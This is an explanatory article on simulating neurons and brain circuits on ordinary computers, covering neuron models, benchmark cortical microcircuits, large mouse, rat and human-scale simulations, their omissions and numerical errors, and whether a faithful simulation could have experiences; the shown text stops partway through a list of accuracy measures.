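# Simulating nervous systems on ordinary computers: approximations, fidelity and claims about experience

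## What does a computer do when it simulates neurons?

To simulate a nervous system, researchers write equations for nerve cells and their connections, and a program calculates how the cells' activity changes over time. Neuroscientists use these simulations to test whether a circuit's known wiring explains its recorded activity, and to run experiments that would be impossible on a living animal. Some programs model a single cell in great detail, while the largest model billions of very simple cells. Many run on ordinary data-centre processors. Philosophers have long asked whether a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain would have experiences of its own or only describe that brain, and any answer depends on what the program computes.

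### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its membrane separates different concentrations of charged atoms (ions) inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across it. At rest, the inside is at roughly −65 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. If incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, it jumps by about 100 mV and falls back within a few milliseconds. Neuroscientists call this pulse a spike, or action potential.

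The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the contact points through which it affects other neurons. An excitatory synapse slightly raises the receiving cell's voltage, bringing that cell closer to a spike of its own, and an inhibitory synapse slightly lowers it. The transmission delay, the time the spike takes to get from one cell to the next, is about a millisecond between neighbouring cells in the cortex.

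### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most very large simulations keep only a little of this biology. Their usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces the whole cell to one voltage. The voltage decays towards rest and adds up its inputs, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron emits a spike and resets. van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, write the equation as

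$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E_L) + R_m I(t)$$

Here V is the membrane voltage, E_L is the resting voltage, I is the input current and R_m is the membrane resistance. The time constant τ_m sets how quickly V returns to rest. With no input, the distance from rest shrinks to about 37 per cent of its value in one time constant. In their simulations τ_m is 10 milliseconds (ms), R_m is 40 megaohms and E_L is −65 mV. A separate rule produces the spikes. When V reaches −50 mV, the program records a spike, resets V to −65 mV and holds it there for 2 ms.

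A computer cannot follow V continuously, so it advances the network in jumps of fixed length. This length is the time step, h, and 0.1 ms is typical in neuroscience. For an equation this simple the jump itself needs no approximation. If the current stays constant during the step, the solution is

$$V(t+h) = E_L + (V(t) - E_L)\,e^{-h/\tau_m} + R_m I\,(1 - e^{-h/\tau_m})$$

With a 10 ms time constant and a 0.1 ms step, the factor e^(−h/τ_m) is 0.99005, so at each step the neuron keeps about 99 per cent of its distance from rest and gains about 1 per cent of R_m I. With a steady input current of 500 picoamperes (pA), R_m I is 20 mV and the voltage climbs towards −45 mV, which is above the threshold.

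| Step | Simulated time (ms) | Voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −65.00 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −64.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −64.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −64.41 |
| 138 | 13.8 | −50.03 |
| 139 | 13.9 | −49.98: spike, reset to −65 |

The exact solution crosses the threshold at 13.86 ms, but the program checks only at the end of each step, so it records the spike at 13.9 ms. After the 2 ms hold, the voltage starts rising again, and the neuron fires every 15.9 ms, or about 63 times a second.

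In a network the current is not steady. Each excitatory spike that arrives adds a jump of about 88 pA, which then fades with a time constant of 0.5 ms, losing about 18 per cent at every step. Potjans and Diesmann (2011), in *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features*, chose this jump to raise the voltage by 0.15 mV on average, so a resting neuron, which is 15 mV below threshold, would need about a hundred spikes at once to reach it. The fading current also has an exact solution. *Integrating neural models using exact integration*, part of the documentation for the widely used simulation program NEST, shows how to combine current and voltage in one small table of multipliers. The program calculates the table once and reuses it at every step, so updating a neuron takes a few multiplications and additions.

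### The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron

In the integrate-and-fire model the modeller puts the spike in by hand. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron produces it from the flow of ions. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured currents through the membrane of a giant nerve fibre, and Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, divided the total into a part that charges the membrane and three parts that ions carry through it. In modern notation:

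$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I(t) - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L)$$

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C, and I(t) is the input current. The sodium term describes sodium ions flowing in through their own channels, which raises the voltage, and the potassium term describes potassium ions flowing out, which lowers it again. The last term is a small leak, mostly of chloride. Each g is the conductance when every channel of that type is open, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop, about +50 mV for sodium and −77 mV for potassium.

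The remaining letters, m, h and n, are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels are open. Each follows an equation of its own, such as

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(V)(1-m) - \beta_m(V)\,m$$

where α and β are opening and closing rates that depend on the voltage. EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a chapter from a 2002 textbook by Wulfram Gerstner and Werner Kistler, traces how a spike follows from this. A rise in voltage increases m and opens sodium channels. Sodium rushes in, the voltage rises further, and still more channels open. The variable h reacts more slowly and shuts the sodium current off, while the potassium current, also slow, pulls the voltage below its resting level. No line of the equations mentions a threshold, yet the model behaves almost as if it had one: a 1 ms pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike, and a pulse of 6.9 does not.

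The Hodgkin-Huxley model is much closer to biology than a reset rule, but its equations are still fitted to data. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of n because it matched their potassium curves reasonably well. They wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have matched better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They also warned that their physical interpretation of the equations was unlikely to be correct. The model needs four changing quantities, while the simpler neuron needs a voltage and a current. It also has no exact formula for the next step, so programs have to approximate that step.

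### The update cycle

A program that simulates a network of neurons repeats one short routine. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, describes the common "clock-driven" design. The program first advances every neuron by one time step. It then checks which neurons have crossed the threshold and spiked, and looks up the list of synapses for each one. Because spikes take time to reach other neurons, the program stores their effects in a circular buffer with one slot per future time step. If each step is 0.1 ms, a spike with a delay of 1.5 ms goes 15 slots ahead. When the simulation reaches that slot, the program adds the stored amount to the receiving neuron's current.

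On large machines, spikes must also travel between processors. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) therefore divides each round of a NEST simulation into four phases: updating the neurons, sorting their spikes into outgoing buffers, exchanging the buffers, and delivering the spikes to their targets. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) times the same four phases in newer versions of NEST.

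In the cortex, all membranes change continuously and at the same time. On a computer, one processor core updates hundreds of neurons one after another for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and simulated time does not advance while the machine delivers spikes. The update order does not affect the result, provided that every transmission delay lasts at least one time step, because then no neuron can affect another within the step. "Event-driven" programs instead recalculate a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. They avoid rounding spike times to a grid, but Brette and colleagues note that they are harder to write and suit fewer kinds of neuron.

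### The workload of a square millimetre of cortex

A model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in final form in 2014 has become the standard test of how fast machines can do all this. It represents the neurons beneath one square millimetre of early sensory cortex. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 0.3 billion synapses, though *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as on the order of a hundred thousand neurons and a billion synapses. The neurons fall into eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. The program connects neurons at random, with a probability that depends on which populations they belong to. Random spikes or a constant current stand in for input from the rest of the brain.

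Ten seconds of this network's activity contain about 2.47 million spikes, or only about three per neuron per second. Each spike travels along all of its neuron's outgoing connections. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) reports an average of 3,873 connections per neuron, so the spikes produce about 9.6 billion synaptic events, each of which adds one number to one neuron's future input. To simulate those ten seconds, the program also updates each neuron 100,000 times, for a total of about 7.7 billion updates, nearly all of which end without a spike.

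Brette and colleagues express the cost of one simulated second as

$$c_U\frac{N}{h} + c_P\,F\,N\,p$$

for N neurons that fire F times a second and have p synapses each, where c_U is the cost of one update and c_P that of passing on one spike. Halving the time step doubles the first term and leaves the second alone. More elaborate neurons also raise only the first term, while denser wiring raises only the second.

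A synapse in such a program is an entry in a table. In Al Hafiz and Podobas's system, each entry uses 64 bits to store the synapse's strength, its delay, the address of the receiving neuron and two bits of bookkeeping, so the wiring of the whole square millimetre fits into about 2.4 gigabytes.

### Sharing the work, and the real-time factor

Programs run faster by dividing the neurons among many processor cores. Each core stores the synapses that lead to its own neurons, updates those neurons independently, and then exchanges spikes with the other cores before the next round. The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the simulated time. A factor of 32 means the simulation runs 32 times slower than real time, and a factor below 1 means it runs faster.

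In 2018, van Albada and colleagues' fastest simulation of the microcircuit on a conventional computing cluster used twelve machines and took about 2.5 times as long as the activity it simulated. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, reduced this factor to 0.67 on one machine with 128 cores, so ten simulated seconds took less than seven. Adding a second machine reduced it only to 0.53, partly because cores spend time waiting for data from memory. Communication also limits speed. At a hundred times real time, a machine would have one microsecond for each 0.1 ms step, and a message between two computers takes about half a microsecond even on a modern link. The fastest full-size run in the survey by Senk and colleagues used 35 reprogrammable chips and reached a factor of 0.05.

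The real-time factor describes the machine, not the simulated network. A slow run and a fast run of the same program go through the same 100,000 steps, and a simulated neuron that fires every 15.9 ms of simulated time does so in both. The factor also does not measure the quality of the results, since, as van Albada and colleagues point out, a program can reach a very inaccurate answer arbitrarily quickly.

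### Three separate questions

A simulation, in the broad sense, is any calculation of how a model of some system behaves. An emulation is a simulation meant to match a brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a stated level of detail, as well as its outputs. A phenomenal state, or experience, is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for experience, whatever performs it.

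With these terms in place, it is easier to keep apart three questions that discussions of simulated brains tend to run together.

How accurately the program solves its equations is a matter of numerical error, which researchers can check without looking at a brain. Van Albada and colleagues ran the microcircuit in NEST and on SpiNNaker, a machine built from specialised chips, and compared each result with a more precise solution that does not round spike times to the time grid. They compared the statistics of the activity because individual spike times differ between runs.

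**Do the equations match a brain?** A program can solve its equations accurately even when they describe the brain wrongly. Before Potjans and Diesmann, several groups had simulated cortical circuits with wiring based on anatomical data, but none had reported firing rates for each cell type that agreed with recordings. This was true both of models with simple neurons and of detailed models that divided each neuron's branches into many small compartments, so Potjans and Diesmann suspected the wiring maps. When they combined two maps and corrected for what each had missed, the simulated rates agreed with recordings from awake animals, including the low rate of excitatory cells in the upper layers. This is good evidence about firing rates in a generic patch of cortex, but it falls far short of a match with any particular animal's brain, which the model was never meant to provide.

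**Would a matching simulation have experiences?** Spike statistics cannot settle this, however closely the simulation's match those of the tissue. A computational functionalist would expect an emulation that performed the right computation to have experiences, but would still have to say which computation that is and how much of the biology it includes. Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical make-up of living tissue could accept all the measurements and still deny that the program feels anything.

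## What do large simulations leave out?

The cortical microcircuit that serves as the standard speed test omits much of the biology, such as the neurons' branches and all changes in synapse strength. Larger models use various combinations of these and other shortcuts. A bigger computer could make the shortcuts that save time or memory unnecessary, but not the ones that fill in for measurements nobody has made.

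### Simpler cells and synapses

Most neurons receive much of their input on long branches called dendrites, and a signal that arrives far out on a branch weakens on its way to the cell body. Detailed models reproduce this by dividing the branches into compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculating the current that flows between neighbouring ones. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a single voltage and no branches, so modellers call it a point neuron. Replacing a 300-compartment cell with a point neuron leaves one voltage to update instead of 300 and removes the ion-channel equations.

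A point neuron leaves out where its synapses sit. A synapse at the tip of a branch differs from one beside the cell body only if the modeller gives it a different strength or time course. Two inputs that would affect each other in a real neuron because they sit on the same small branch simply add up in the model. In many real neurons, the spike also travels back from the cell body into the dendrites, which a point neuron doesn't have.

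Some models keep the branches but make them passive. A passive dendrite works like a leaky cable, in which voltage fades as it spreads, so distant inputs arrive weaker and later. Real dendrites also contain ion channels that open when the voltage rises, which lets them amplify an input or produce a small local spike. Passive models omit these channels, which reduces computation because a full set of Hodgkin-Huxley channels adds three equations to every compartment. The modeller also doesn't have to estimate how many channels sit on branches too thin to record from easily.

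The synapse model that needs the least computation has a fixed strength, so every arriving spike has the same effect. Real synapses grow stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes. They release their chemical transmitter partly at random, and learning can change their strength for years. Simulating all this requires several numbers and an update rule for each synapse, and synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, also point out that spikes take milliseconds, while learning takes seconds or longer and rewiring takes months. A simulation with a real-time factor of 32 would need 32 days to cover one day of learning. Fixed strengths avoid this problem, but they leave the network unable to store anything in its synapses.

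### Wiring without a map

No complete connectome of a mammalian brain exists. The largest piece of mouse brain with densely mapped wiring is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Modellers therefore use statistics to generate connections. The simplest method, used in the microcircuit model, connects neurons at random with probabilities that depend on their types.

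The Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss university EPFL, used a more elaborate method for the rat. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of eight subregions of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. It has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. The neurons have full branches, with ion channels in the dendrites as well as the cell body, and their synapses strengthen and weaken with use over short periods. Each cell copies or varies one of 1,017 reconstructed neurons, so the model uses each reconstruction about 4,000 times on average. For local wiring, the program places synapses where one cell's output fibre passes close to another's dendrite, then prunes them until their density matches measurements.

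This method assumes that closeness largely determines which cells connect, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider a significant limitation. The resulting network has plausible statistics but doesn't reproduce the wiring of any actual rat. Isbister and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference affects activity. They built a second version that kept the same rules for building each cell, but whose inhibitory neurons followed targeting rules seen in electron-microscope images of mouse cortex. In that version, inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach the firing rates recorded in animals. Excitatory cells' responses to stimuli grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones.

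### Borrowed data and background noise

The rat model also needed measurements that nobody had made in the right animal. Isbister and colleagues filled these gaps with three "data generalisations", applying mouse data to the rat, adult data to a two-week-old animal, and data from the hindlimb and whisker areas of the somatosensory cortex to the whole modelled region. This saves years of experiments, but it makes the model a composite of several animals, and any real difference between species, ages or regions becomes an error that is hard to detect using the model alone. The tests had the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some relied on whisker stimulation, although the model excludes the main whisker area, and that others used stimuli typical of vision research.

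Even a large piece of cortex gets most of its input from elsewhere. In the rat model, 66 per cent of the synapses are missing because they would come from the rest of the brain. The modellers replaced them with noisy input to each cell body and tuned its strength separately for different layers and cell types. The noise keeps the neurons about as active as they would be in an animal and avoids simulating tens of millions of other cells. But it carries no information about what the animal is seeing or doing. The modelled tissue also cannot influence the source of its input, so the model leaves out every loop that runs out through the rest of the brain and back.

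Within these limits, the rat model has unusually good support. Its builders fixed each value at the level where someone had measured it. They did not readjust synapse strengths to improve the network's behaviour, which left only ten free parameters, all describing the outside input. The model matched recorded firing rates layer by layer and the timing of responses to within milliseconds. It also reproduced five laboratory experiments, two of which had been used for calibration. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that quite different combinations of parameters can produce similar activity, so a match does not prove that the mechanism is right. The reviewers at *eLife* found the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

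### Neuromodulators, glia and growth

The largest simulations of mammalian brains leave out neuromodulators, glia, and the brain's growth of new synapses and removal of old ones. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how large numbers of neurons respond. Glia are the brain's other main cells, and their jobs include clearing away used transmitter and regulating the ions around neurons.

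Nobody knows what the full equations would look like, so it is difficult to say how much computing these omissions save. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the functional importance of glia as poorly understood. A brain moves between sleep and waking partly through its own chemistry, while a model without neuromodulators stays in whatever state its parameters put it in. In the Blue Brain work, for example, the awake and anaesthetised versions of the cortex are different settings of the model. It is a separate question whether any of the missing biology matters for experience.

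### How much memory do the synapses need?

A rough estimate shows why modellers economise on synapses. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. The whole mouse cortex has about 10 million neurons. If the rest of it resembles that sample, and the program stores one strength per synapse as an ordinary 4-byte number, the total is

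$$10^7 \times 4{,}400 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 176\ \text{gigabytes}$$

The same calculation for a human brain is less certain, because estimates of its synapse count differ by a factor of ten.

| Tissue | Synapses assumed | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 44 billion | 0.18 terabytes |
| Human neocortex | 164 trillion | 660 terabytes |
| Whole human brain, low estimate | 100 trillion | 400 terabytes |
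| Whole human brain, high estimate | 1,000 trillion | 4,000 terabytes |

The low estimate for the whole brain is smaller than the separate estimate for the neocortex alone, so it is probably too low.

Storing one number per synapse is also the bare minimum. The 64-bit entries described earlier, which also hold the target and the delay, would double every figure in the table. The mouse cortex would then take about 350 gigabytes instead of 176, more than the 288 gigabytes on a current high-end graphics processor. Synapses that learn need still more memory. Some programs avoid most of this storage by regenerating connections from a random-number formula each time a spike has to be delivered.

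The online edition of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a complete working model would take 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse brain and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for a human one. Estimates of the required computing speed are much less settled. For the mouse brain, one edition gives about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second and the other gives 5 to 10 quadrillion. According to both editions, memory and the links between processors are now the main hardware bottlenecks at the scale of mammalian brains.

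### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a team led by researchers at Seattle's Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. The model has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions, and uses data from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and long-range connections. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. The published animation shows the cortex at rest.

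Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, so the program computes billions of voltages, whereas a point-neuron model of the same size would compute 9 million. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute investigator who worked on the project, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

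The cells are "perisomatic", which means "around the cell body". According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the simulation program, the branches have the shape of real, reconstructed neurons, but the main ion channels sit around the cell body, and a simplified artificial stub replaces the output fibre. The cell body can therefore produce Hodgkin-Huxley spikes, while the dendrites mostly carry signals passively. "Hundreds of compartments" fairly describes the cell's geometry, but most of those compartments do much less than the corresponding pieces of a living dendrite. The rat model has half as many neurons, but its cells are more detailed.

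The released software has further limits, according to its documentation. It offers one kind of synapse, whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. It places synapses at random on the branches, within rules about which populations connect. It accepts only a constant current as outside input, so a user cannot feed in spikes recorded from an eye or a whisker without extending the program. The model also seems to have fewer synapses per neuron than the tissue. Its 26 billion synapses average about 2,900 per neuron, roughly two-thirds of the figure for the reconstructed cubic millimetre.

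Arkhipov said that the simulation lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input, and that adding them would require much more data than exists. The simulation also covers only the cortex, while the whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Arkhipov estimated that a model of a macaque brain, which has 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The Allen Institute's press release calls the simulation a "virtual copy" of the mouse cortex, but the evidence better supports Arkhipov's more cautious description of it as a demonstration of technical feasibility.

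### Human-scale models

Point neurons allow much larger simulations, but a large total can hide how little detail each cell has. In 2009 researchers at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons, a number they compared to the cortex of a cat. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a later simulator, reports that the run used 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and was about 643 times slower than real time for every spike per second that the average neuron fired. It also gives the number of synapses as 0.887 trillion, which is probably a slip, because the title of IBM's own paper gives 10 trillion. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, called IBM's claim a hoax in an open letter to the company, objecting that the simulated cells were mere points without branches or realistic ion channels. IBM had shown that a computer could handle a cat-sized number of units, but the dispute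 was over whether that justified naming the result after a cat.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. Their model has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, spread over more than 14,000 graphics processors. To reach that size they gave up cell detail, and Wang and Aimone describe the neurons as simplified and homogeneous. The model also has only 5 to 48 per cent of a real brain's synapses, depending on which estimate is right. The researchers fitted it to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task. Such scans track blood oxygen, which changes slowly and reflects the combined activity of very many neurons, so a good fit puts almost no constraint on how individual cells behave.

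Wang and Aimone expect the tradeoff between size and detail to become harder. In today's largest models, passing spikes across synapses takes more computing than updating neurons. They speculate that simulating branched cells and learning could eventually reverse this, and could push the total computing required far beyond what conventional supercomputers can handle.

A still larger run followed in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells with fixed synapses, and random spikes provide background input even though the model nominally covers the whole brain. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they judged that the biological evidence could not yet support reliable values for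 it across the brain.

The model's wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which divides the brain into a grid of small blocks called voxels. The scans determine how many neurons each voxel gets and what share of its connections goes to each other voxel. The model spreads 16 billion cortical neurons across 18,432 voxels, or about 870,000 neurons in each. The remaining 70 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, share only 1,536 voxels, with about 46 million in each. The scans provide no wiring at scales smaller than a voxel, so the program draws individual connections at random.

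| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat somatosensory cortex (2024) | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 3,100 | Branched, with channels in the dendrites |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Branched, with main channels near the cell body |
| IBM "cat-scale" (2009) | 1.6 billion | about 10 trillion | about 6,000 | Points |
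| Fudan human-scale (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Points |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Points |

Feng and colleagues illustrated the model's behaviour by plotting spikes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels under a "normal" and an "epilepsy" setting. The epileptic version fires in more irregular clusters, as one might expect, but this compares one simulation with another. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain-scan signals, and regard it as a promising direction for research. CerebroSim is strong evidence that a machine can now hold and update a human-sized number of simple neurons, but much weaker evidence about how a human brain behaves.

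### Data as the main bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that experimental data is now the more fundamental limit on brain models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the survey's short summary, names data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1 per cent of its brain, but the methods that reach such numbers are too slow to catch every spike. No one has simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons with single-spike precision. The largest reconstructed sample of human brain tissue is about one cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 identified cells. When it was first released, experts had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

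A complete wiring map of the mouse would help but would be expensive. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that the project would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Automated tracing has since improved considerably, which should reduce the cost of correction.

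The map would also leave many parameter values unknown. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine what each one does. Recordings of activity could supply some of the missing values, but data on wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare. Observing neurons without intervening is often not enough to determine a single set of parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen cells on or off and measure how the others respond. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review of mean-field models, points out that large spiking simulations are poorly suited to trying many parameter values or to matching a particular person, because they require so much computation and have so many variables.

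The survey's definition of a "minimal brain emulation" allows point neurons, provided that the model includes nearly all of the brain's cells, distinguishes their types and works at the timescale of spikes. It also requires an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses. The Fudan model and CerebroSim fall short of this standard because of their wiring, which a larger supercomputer would not fix. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away, and that of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish three to eight years away.

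Nobody yet knows which of the omitted details a faithful model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out in worms, fish larvae and flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to measure wiring, activity and molecules in the same individual. Modellers could then test which biological details improve a model's predictions before anyone pays to collect those details for a mouse.

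## Does a simplified network keep the same activity?

A simplified network may behave differently because its makers left out some of the biology or because the computer solves the remaining equations inaccurately. Modellers have to rule out computing errors first, or they may mistake the effect of a poorly chosen time step for a finding about the brain.

### Errors from the time step

In the earlier example of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a steady input, small timing errors build up. With steps of 0.1 ms, the program records the first spike about 0.04 ms late and resets the voltage late, so the next cycle also starts late. After one simulated second and 63 spikes, the neuron is about 2.3 ms behind the exact solution. With steps of 1 ms, it would be almost 9 ms behind. A program can also miss a spike if the voltage crosses the threshold and falls back between two checks.

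In a network, rounding spikes to a time grid makes neurons that should fire a few hundredths of a millisecond apart fire at exactly the same moment. Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight*, note that this artificially increases synchrony, although other errors are larger in the cortical microcircuit. The microcircuit still needs a fairly fine grid. The designers of the SpiNNaker machine built it to run in real time with steps of 1 ms. According to Senk and colleagues, the first team to run the microcircuit on it found that accurate activity required steps of 0.1 ms, and with those steps their software ran 20 times slower than real time.

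More elaborate neurons can go wrong in a more dramatic way. Touboul (2010), in *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models*, studied a popular model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which has two changing quantities:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - w + I, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = a(bv - w)$$

Here v is the voltage, I is the input, and w is an adaptation variable for the slower processes that hold a cell back after it fires. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v, and adds a fixed amount to w. With the settings Touboul chose, the correct solution is a burst of two spikes, then a pause, then another burst.

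These equations have no simple formula for the next step, so many programs use Euler's method. They calculate how fast v is changing now, multiply by the length of the step, and add the result to v. This works well while v changes slowly. Near a spike, the squared term makes v climb faster and faster, so the slope at the start of a step is too small for the rest of it. The simulated spike therefore comes late, with the wrong value of w. The reset removes the error in v but not the error in w, which affects the timing of the next spike.

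Touboul found that steps shorter than 0.025 ms reproduced the bursts. With steps longer than 0.05 ms, the bursts disappeared and the neuron fired single, evenly spaced spikes. The 0.1 ms step typical in network simulations is therefore too long to reproduce the bursts. Neuroscientists use firing patterns like these to tell cell types apart, so the error would make one type of neuron look like another.

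This was a demanding test, because the settings put the neuron close to the boundary between the two patterns. Its result doesn't apply to leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage a program can advance exactly. Touboul's own algorithm avoids the need for a tiny step by switching method near a spike, where it calculates the time at which v reaches each new value instead of the value of v at each new time. It needed about 2,000 operations for a run in which Euler's method, with steps of 0.01 ms, would need 100,000.

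### Timing errors and learning

How much a timing error matters depends on what the network does with its spikes. Brette and colleagues fed the same sequence of random inputs to a single integrate-and-fire neuron at time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms, and compared the results with those of an event-driven program that calculates exact spike times. The runs soon differed. Under strong input, small errors could add up until a spike came noticeably late, disappeared, or appeared where the exact solution had none. Over long periods, though, the neuron's firing statistics stayed the same.

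They then connected 225 such neurons to one another. In a network this small, all or most of the cells occasionally fired at once. Changing the time step could delay one of these events, cancel it, or create a new one. The average firing rates again changed very little, so a researcher who looked only at rates would have missed these differences.

Timing errors matter most when synapses learn from the order of spikes. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a common learning rule, a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. Suppose three inputs arrive within one time step, and the first two are enough to make the neuron fire. With exact timing, the first two synapses grow stronger and the third grows weaker, because its input came after the spike. A clock-driven program moves all three inputs to the end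 of the step, treats them all as causes of the spike, and strengthens all three synapses.

One such mistake changes the network slightly, which changes its later spikes and therefore what it learns next. Brette and colleagues followed a single neuron with 1,000 learning synapses and found that timing precision affected even its average firing rate and the distribution of its synaptic strengths. Some synapses grew stronger at one precision and weaker at another. The very large models described earlier mostly avoid this problem because their synapses never change, so their good numerical record is weak evidence that models with learning will be equally reliable.

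### Rounding errors

Computers also round numbers. A double-precision number takes 64 bits and has about 16 significant digits, while a single-precision number takes 32 bits and has about seven. Some special-purpose machines use far fewer bits for each synaptic strength. SpiNNaker uses 16, and BrainScaleS, which has analogue circuits for neurons, uses six, enough for 64 different values.

Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. In single precision, 100,000,000 plus 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A simulated neuron adds up currents from thousands of synapses, and two correct programs may add them in different orders. The resulting differences are usually far smaller than in this example, but they occasionally move a spike by one time step.

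Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, measured this effect by running the cortical microcircuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a user can rewire for a particular job. When they kept the neurons' voltages and currents in double precision, the chip produced exactly the same spikes as the standard program NEST. In single precision the spikes differed, mainly because of the order of the additions.

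### How one spike changes a whole network

Small errors grow in networks of this kind. An excitatory spike in the microcircuit typically raises the voltage of thousands of other neurons by about 0.15 mV each. For most of them this makes no immediate difference, but a neuron that was 0.1 mV short of its threshold now fires, and its spike reaches thousands more. This new spike makes other neurons fire slightly earlier, or slightly later if it is inhibitory. Each altered spike alters others, until the two versions of the network have quite different spikes everywhere.

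In 2008, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a model of the cortex and thalamus with a million neurons. The firing of the whole network soon diverged from that of an unaltered run. Dasbach and colleagues describe networks like the microcircuit as often chaotic, meaning that tiny disturbances grow. When they altered the microcircuit's synaptic strengths, the individual spike times changed, but plots of the activity looked much the same.

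The sensitivity comes from the equations, so a better computer wouldn't remove it. Two programs can both solve the model accurately and still produce different firing times for a given neuron ten seconds into the simulation. Even if an emulation of a particular brain had a perfect map and perfect equations, a minute error in one starting voltage would eventually make its spikes differ from those of the original.

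### Judging accuracy by statistics

Researchers therefore compare the statistics of the activity instead of individual spikes. Three measures have become standard for the microcircuit.

- The firing rate is a neuron's number of spikes divided by the length of the recording.
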